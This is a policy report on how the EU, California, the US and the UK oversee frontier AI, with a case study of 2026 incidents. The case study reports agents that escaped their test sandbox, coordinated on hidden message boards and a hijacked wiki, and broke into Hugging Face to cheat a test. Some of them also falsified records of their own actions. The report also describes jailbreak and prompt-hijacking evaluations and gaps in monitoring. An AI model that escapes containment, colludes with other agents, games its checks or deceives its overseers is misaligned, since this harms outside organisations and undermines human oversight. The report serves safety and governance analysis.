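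Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission, although Meta refused in 2025. Providers that haven't signed have the same legal duties and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggests that these providers compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about them.

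### Powers to ask, test and order

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains responsible for it. If a provider writes in its model report that outside evaluators spent three weeks with the model, the Office could demand the contract, the login records and the evaluators' first draft.

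Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, so the Office cannot use it to demand records from the cloud company that rented out the chips or from the evaluators.

Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of national representatives. The Office can do this if the provider's answers are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in which case it does not have to request documents first.

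The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In its decision, the Commission specifies the kind of access it wants and can set minimum connection speeds so that a provider cannot slow the tests. Access can extend to source code, the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can match any level of access the provider's own employees have.

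The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do. A provider that could read the test questions might train the model to pass them, or prepare explanations for the failures before officials had finished. Seth and Sankarapu wrote that verifiers lack the internal access needed to look for signs of a model hiding its abilities, and these rules also remove that obstacle, at least on paper.

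Outside experts may run the evaluation for the Commission. To judge their independence, the Commission considers shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any model provider during at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best-qualified testers, because much of the experience testing unreleased models comes from working with the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

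Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to comply with Article 53, as well as safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The wording is slightly odd, because a demand for safeguards must follow an evaluation, while a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would want strong evidence before a recall, if only because the provider could challenge it in court. If a provider offers safeguards during talks with the Office, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

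In an urgent case, the July 2026 rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, refuses a measure requested under Article 93, denies access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with 20 billion euros in turnover, that is 600 million euros, compared with a maximum of a million dollars per violation in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It takes commitments under the Code into account when it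 sets the amount. It has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court.

The rule on misleading information appears alongside the rule on ignoring an Article 91 request, and is most naturally read as covering answers to such requests. A company may therefore face no penalty under this rule for a false statement in a blog post until the Office asks it to confirm the statement. In California, the same statement could itself be a violation if it concerned catastrophic risk.

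### The Scientific Panel and other sources of evidence

The Office also has several sources of information besides the providers. The main one is the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts whom the Commission appoints for two-year terms. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, whose proposals for auditing AI developers came up earlier.

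The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert must identify the provider and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. A majority of members must support it, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the Office two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only once the Office has all the information it has asked for.

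Panel members can also obtain confidential documents, but only through the Office. If a third of the members agree, the member in charge of a task can ask the Office to send a provider a formal request. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task see the reply. These limits protect trade secrets, but most of the members voting on an alert may have only public research and their own tests to rely on. Members cannot work for a provider, or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel therefore more often gives the Office a second opinion on documents the Office already has than new evidence from inside a company.

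Such evidence is more likely to come from employees. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, a complaint tool for the public, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model when enforcement began. Whistleblowers can remain anonymous, but people using the other two channels must identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Companies that build on a model also have useful evidence, because they see when it falls short of its documentation.

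The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser to support its work on testing and evaluating models. The European Commission describes him as known for work on the safety, verification and control of systems that use AI. His appointment adds technical judgement but no new legal access, and it does not settle whether the Office has enough staff to use the access it already has.

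### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, officials could only talk to providers. The Commission still describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, to be followed by formal powers when they are not enough. Companies may admit problems more readily in a conversation than in a document that could later support a fine, but outsiders cannot tell how hard the officials pressed them.

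The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

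Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how the companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Only some developers of the most advanced models received these questions, because others had already been in close contact with officials. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of training content.

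The word "simple" has a legal meaning in other EU laws. In competition cases, and under the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the Commission can send either a simple request or a binding decision. A company can't be fined for ignoring a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a false answer. It must reply to a decision. Article 91 of the AI Act does not make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request. The Commission nonetheless appears to follow the older two-step practice. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it still does not reply.

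In September a journalist asked the Commission about the OpenAI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents. But the only formal power it was then known to have used against model providers was the power to request information.

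In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to the account of that report in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke about the requests that month, but she said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If the report is right, this is the clearest case so far of the Office refusing to accept a developer's own selection of evidence.

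Constantin also reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover these cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The dispute is especially important for models that only employees use. The Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the duties can apply to in-house use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A company could argue that its use of an experimental model meets neither condition. If the company is right, the Office's strongest powers would not cover the model until release.

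In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had announced no fine, model evaluation or withdrawal, and it had not published the companies' answers. Three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, but a company can release several new models while an investigation of one is under way, and the answers may then concern a model that few customers still use.

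### Claims the Office can test and claims it has to accept

The Office can test most claims about what a model does if it uses Article 92. Its experts should compare the model they receive with the one customers use, since a provider could supply a more cautious version. Experts with employee-level access could also test whether models have become harder to monitor, by giving them tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour and counting how often their written reasoning reveals it.

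Tests can verify only part of a security claim. Experts with access to the hosting computers can look for weaknesses and check whether a test environment has a route to the internet. But they would be examining the system as it is that day, perhaps after months of repairs. To find out how it was set up when an agent escaped, they need old configuration files and logs, which the provider holds.

The Office depends on documents to check how much compute a company used for training, where the training data came from and what the company decided before release. It can compare the documents with one another and with whistleblowers' accounts, and the threat of a fine gives the company a reason to be accurate. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, several research and advocacy groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the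 capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The Office already has the legal access to check evaluation results and mainly needs people and machines to repeat the tests. Checking compute would require more, probably including records from cloud companies, which Article 91 does not cover.

The Office also lacks a clear right to search a laboratory for evidence about a model. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that amendments which took effect in July 2026 gave it new powers, including on-site inspections. But these accompany its new role in supervising AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, built by the same company or group that developed the underlying model. The related penalties in *Article 75c* apply to the operators of those systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted,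 while the amendments were still under negotiation, that the proposed delay to other parts of the Act did not directly affect the Office's powers over models in Articles 91 to 93. The Office might therefore be able to inspect a company's premises to check its chatbot, but have to ask in writing how the company tested the underlying model.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, among other things. These powers do not make that number any easier to check. The Office can demand logs, but they will not help if the company failed to record what its agent did or never noticed the break-in.

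## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what had to be reported and what was

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, caught a large group of AI agents intruding on its servers. The agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, belonged to OpenAI. During a test of their hacking ability, they had escaped their test environment, worked together although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and broken into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test. California and the EU both had reporting laws in force by then, but it is doubtful whether either required OpenAI to report the break-in.

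### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published about six weeks after the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | An agent gets internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and going online |
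| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agent traffic knocks out the shared service, then repairs the service and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents find a way into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to agents still active in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the Hugging Face intrusion |
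| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had breached its systems. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but gave no date for the discovery. The August timeline puts the alert three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, so OpenAI's earlier statement was accurate but rather flattering to the company.

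OpenAI also admits that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board that an internal team had noticed in late May. The leaders repaired the service and let the tests resume, and the agents rebuilt the board within days.

Outsiders could compare two accounts of this breach because the victim, Hugging Face, had its own records, including more than 17,000 logged events. The Record noted that Hugging Face's first description of how the agents got in differed materially from OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* covered the disclosure, and Fortune (2026) covered the 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July with contributions from OpenAI.

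An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The clauses on model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody was hurt, although OpenAI calls the episode a warning that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. The third clause requires harm from a catastrophic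 risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but the damage was far below that scale.

The fourth kind, deception by the model, is harder to dismiss. The outside investigators found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their dataset had shown clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent had done so on a small scale. Whether this counts depends on three phrases in the Act.

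The deception must be "against the frontier developer". In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the program that marked the test, and their written reasoning never mentioned fooling people. But the marking program belonged to OpenAI, and altered records would mislead any employee who read them. The agents were guarding against a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

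The deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED treats this as excluding the test OpenAI was running, ExploitGym. That reading seems too broad, because ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit flaws in assigned software and does not obviously test whether the model falsifies its records.

Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that a few small trials of record-tampering did not show this. But in its August account, the company called the incident a "warning shot" and described the models as able to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards stop them.

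A developer could defend either answer. But Snow spoke sixteen days before the investigators published their evidence of tampering, so less evidence was public then than now. The emergency office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That describes the law fairly but doesn't address the deception clause. At the hearing where Snow spoke, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

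### The dispute over the EU's exemption for testing

OpenAI did file a report in Europe, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

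The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fit any of these. A site for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents did take some private data, which could involve a breach of fundamental rights if the data included personal information. Whether there was serious harm to property depends on how one values stolen credentials and a large clean-up.

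The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines are not binding, and consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI identified the connection between its agents and the intrusion, the deadline would have been 25 July.

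A second objection would apply even if the harm had been much worse. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c), in his reading, applies to models already on the market. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it was undergoing an internal test. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

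Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude by contrast that OpenAI had to report this breach, though future incidents may not have to be reported. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies against assuming that the Act doesn't cover a model they keep in-house.

The case for a duty to report is helped by the fact that the prototype did not act alone. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also got into Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In its first notice, OpenAI distinguished Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that customers could already use Sol. If Sol was on the EU market, the exemption for pre-market testing would not cover its part in the breach, because the exemption ends when a model is released. OpenAI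 would still have to decide whether copying the data was serious enough to report.

On that argument, the duty to report depends on which model the agents happened to run on. If every agent had run on the prototype, OpenAI would have found it much easier to lawfully keep the same break-in from the AI Office. Because OpenAI chose to report, the Commission did not have to decide whether the duty applied, but the question still matters because a company with no duty to report cannot be late. The AI Office did not need to win this argument to act. As Euronews reported, it is investigating, and its formal questions rest on its separate power to demand information.

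### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI let in outside investigators, which no law required. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

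The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them in-house or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of these and set its period, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded May, when an internal team first noticed something wrong, and the six days after 13 July, when agents were moving deeper into OpenAI's own network.

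The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, how competently OpenAI investigated it, or whether its planned fixes would help. They did not ask whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but did not deal with "OpenAI's organizational failures".

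OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. OpenAI also says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is not a very demanding test. Küsters similarly objects that a suspicious passage may be easy to recognise in one transcript but still get lost among false alarms when a monitor has to process millions of them.

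OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited the published version to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report says so. The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They disclose that they worried a harsh report might deter companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

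Within its agreed scope, the inquiry improved a good deal over time. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the early data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. They could not run the prototype, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Still, the investigators read original records and produced a detailed account of what the agents under investigation did. Unless Bonta's investigation produces documents, readers have only OpenAI's word for what its managers knew in May.

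### Slower disclosures

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach within a day of making the connection. It was slower to disclose a smaller incident from the spring, in which its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

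The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about the wiki but will not say when. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. It is also unclear which rule OpenAI reported under, or whether it had to report at all, since the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable damage. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about their remedies.

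After OpenAI's disclosure in July, the public also learned that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. Anthropic published a detailed report on its incidents.

Some companies knew about an incident but delayed disclosing it. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's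 explanation that the model believed the credentials it guessed were within the scope of the test.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, the research organisation GovAI published Zaheed Kara's brief on these failures, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The facts above support some of its seven recommendations better than others.

1. **Report near misses.** A near miss is a failure that could have caused reportable harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near misses as incidents alongside events that do real harm, and reports of either can reveal new risks or show whether a safeguard works. The best example here is the unauthorised internet access of 26 May. If OpenAI had recognised it as reportable that day, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.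 California's emergency office could not have stopped the tests. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write the event up, and the managers who dealt with the July outage might then have known about it.

2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** The agents' first messages came during training and the break-in came during an evaluation, so a law that covers only released models would miss most of this story. In Europe the change would settle the argument over Article 2(8). Küsters suggests using the Code of Practice or official guidance, which would be quick, but neither can override an exemption in the Act itself. A secure fix probably needs an amendment.

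3. **Require independent investigations of serious cases.** METR's access depended on OpenAI's consent, and so did its list of questions. An investigator with a legal mandate could have started in May and examined the safeguards. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. The difficulty is in deciding which cases are serious enough, and companies would contest that threshold as they contest the present ones.

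4. **Make agents easier to attribute.** Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but had to wait for OpenAI to say whose it was. A reliable way to trace agents would have saved several days and given the police a name. It would help less with agents that act through other people's accounts, as some of these did.

5. **Specify what data developers must keep.** The transcripts METR saw lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity, and some contained false entries that the agents had made. A rule would therefore need to cover original logs that agents cannot alter. It might also cover the model. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype, a sensible precaution that also kept METR from testing it.

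6. **Try out a safe harbour for early, candid reports.** A safe harbour promises reduced penalties, or none, to a company that reports in good faith. It could help where a fine is a real threat. In California there was probably no penalty to waive for staying silent about the breach, and the companies had more reason to fear bad publicity. In Europe, the Commission's reporting template already makes clear that a report does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If a safe harbour had no deadline, a company could wait until a journalist called and then claim protection.

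7. **Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons.** OpenAI has published a long list of changes, including stronger isolation and alerts that page staff when an agent misbehaves. METR agreed not to assess the planned fixes, so the public has OpenAI's description of them and no outside judgement. Sharing lessons looks worthwhile too, since several companies' agents got out of tests within a few months of one another.

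The second and third recommendations would have made the most difference in these cases. Without the second, European rules may not require anyone to report the best-documented breach so far. The third would stop a company under investigation from helping to decide what investigators may ask.

### Objections to wider duties

The practical objection is that reports could overwhelm officials if each forbidden action needed its own form. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents. A regulator with a small staff might well prefer a few useful reports to thousands of trivial ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry's own association, stresses getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors".

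METR's July proposal, as The Decoder describes it, is a reasonable way to limit the load. Companies would log all such incidents and investigate only the most serious in depth. A government could ask for a periodic summary of the log and a prompt report on the worst cases. METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, and a small office could read reports on that many.

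Investigations also cost money and take staff away from repairs. OpenAI's staff answered METR's questions during what METR calls an unusually busy period. The computing credits came to about 400,000 dollars, which is 0.08 per cent of the revenue at which California counts a developer as large. Staff time would add to that, and the burden would be greater for smaller developers. A law could limit full investigations to large developers, as California already does with most of the duties it imposes.

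The worry about discouraging tests is more serious. OpenAI had deliberately weakened safeguards to find out what the models could do. Companies that test harder will discover more bad behaviour, and if every discovery brings paperwork and headlines, the easiest way to look safe is to test less. This matters more in California than in Europe, because the EU requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, while California lets them decide how much testing to do.

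A narrower reporting rule would address much of this. Companies could be required to report only when an agent gets out of its test environment or reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. A company would then not have to report a model that broke into its assigned practice target, however alarming the model's skill, and could run difficult tests freely as long as it contained them. The rule would still have covered the internet access in May, the Hugging Face breach and the wiki.

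A reporting requirement would cover such incidents only after somebody noticed them. Hugging Face detected its intruders before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the agents on the wiki, so a reporting system that relies on developers will miss some of the best evidence. California's portal already accepts reports from the public. Hugging Face could have filed one on 16 July, but the state's emergency office would have had no power to make OpenAI or any other developer say whether the agents were its own.

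## US federal agencies and the UK AI Security Institute: testing and disclosure by agreement

Congress has never passed a law that makes AI developers tell the federal government what their models can do. An executive order required this from October 2023 to January 2025. Since then, federal officials have relied on what developers agree to show them, as the British government has from the start.

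### The reporting order of 2023

President Joe Biden had no AI statute to apply, so he based Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey defence suppliers.

The order covered any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model capable enough to threaten national security. Until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order. Companies had to report:

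- any training of such a model, under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and what security they had in place for them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. That would have given officials a rough check on the figures for individual models. A cluster at the order's threshold could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Officials would therefore have had reason to question a company that reported such a cluster but no large model.

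In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau if it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions could go beyond the order's three subjects to other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

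Officials would therefore have chosen the questions, but the companies would still have run the tests and written the answers. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act itself goes further, letting the government inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to 10,000 dollars or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model, though the prison term might worry its executives.

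Critics argued that Congress had passed the Act to keep the armed forces supplied, and that Biden was stretching it to regulate civilian software. The bureau answered that the armed forces and their contractors would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know how safe and reliable they were. No court settled the question. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never finished the rule. On 23 January, Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's other measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

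### How the two institutes get access

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also tests face recognition software. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

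Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, dates from November 2023 and is part of the technology ministry. Neither body can order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or repair a fault, so each negotiates access with the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, covering major models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

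An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Testing before release remains voluntary under that order.

Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it, lets officials look for faults before customers encounter them. But the developer decides when to hand the model over. A late version leaves little time for testing, and an early one may differ from what customers eventually get. To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They need the finished product to test how well the safeguards work.

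OpenAI described both kinds of access in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could then take over the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI gave the British institute, which was testing its defences against biological misuse, prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that would answer dangerous questions. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

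That account comes from the company whose product had the faults. Much of what the public learns about government tests comes from developers' own blog posts and system cards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it has published only a small fraction. It is reasonable to withhold some findings, because a full description of a successful attack would help attackers and published test questions would soon be useless. But the secrecy also means that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has reported a government test fairly.

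### A DeepSeek evaluation and a Mythos evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on 19 benchmarks. The resulting report was its fullest public one from its first months under that name. CAISI did not need anyone's permission for the evaluation because anyone can download the DeepSeek models' weights, and it ran those models on its own servers.

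The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would come across them.

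In May 2025, DeepSeek said its updated R1 model was approaching the performance of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's results cast doubt on that claim for practical agent tasks but don't quite refute it, because CAISI's comparison included GPT-5, which came out about ten weeks after DeepSeek made the claim. The evaluation also found that one smaller American model performed similarly at 35 per cent lower cost on average, contrary to the common belief that DeepSeek's models were the cheap option.

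DeepSeek's most famous claim was that the final training run of its V3 model took only about $5.6 million worth of computing. CAISI could not have checked that by running the finished model, and it had no way to demand DeepSeek's records. CAISI is also not neutral between American and foreign companies. Its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American industry, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's test results as proof of American dominance. The results may well be right, but other researchers should repeat the tests, which they can do because the model weights are public.

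The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 depended entirely on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally, saying that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The claim was alarming and also good publicity, and few outsiders could check it. The institute published its own results within about a week.

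Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. The UK AI Security Institute also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

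These results come from a body with no product to sell, and they broadly support Anthropic's claim, though they don't show that only the most skilled people could do better. The model succeeded in three of only ten attempts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

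### The British test that reached a real project

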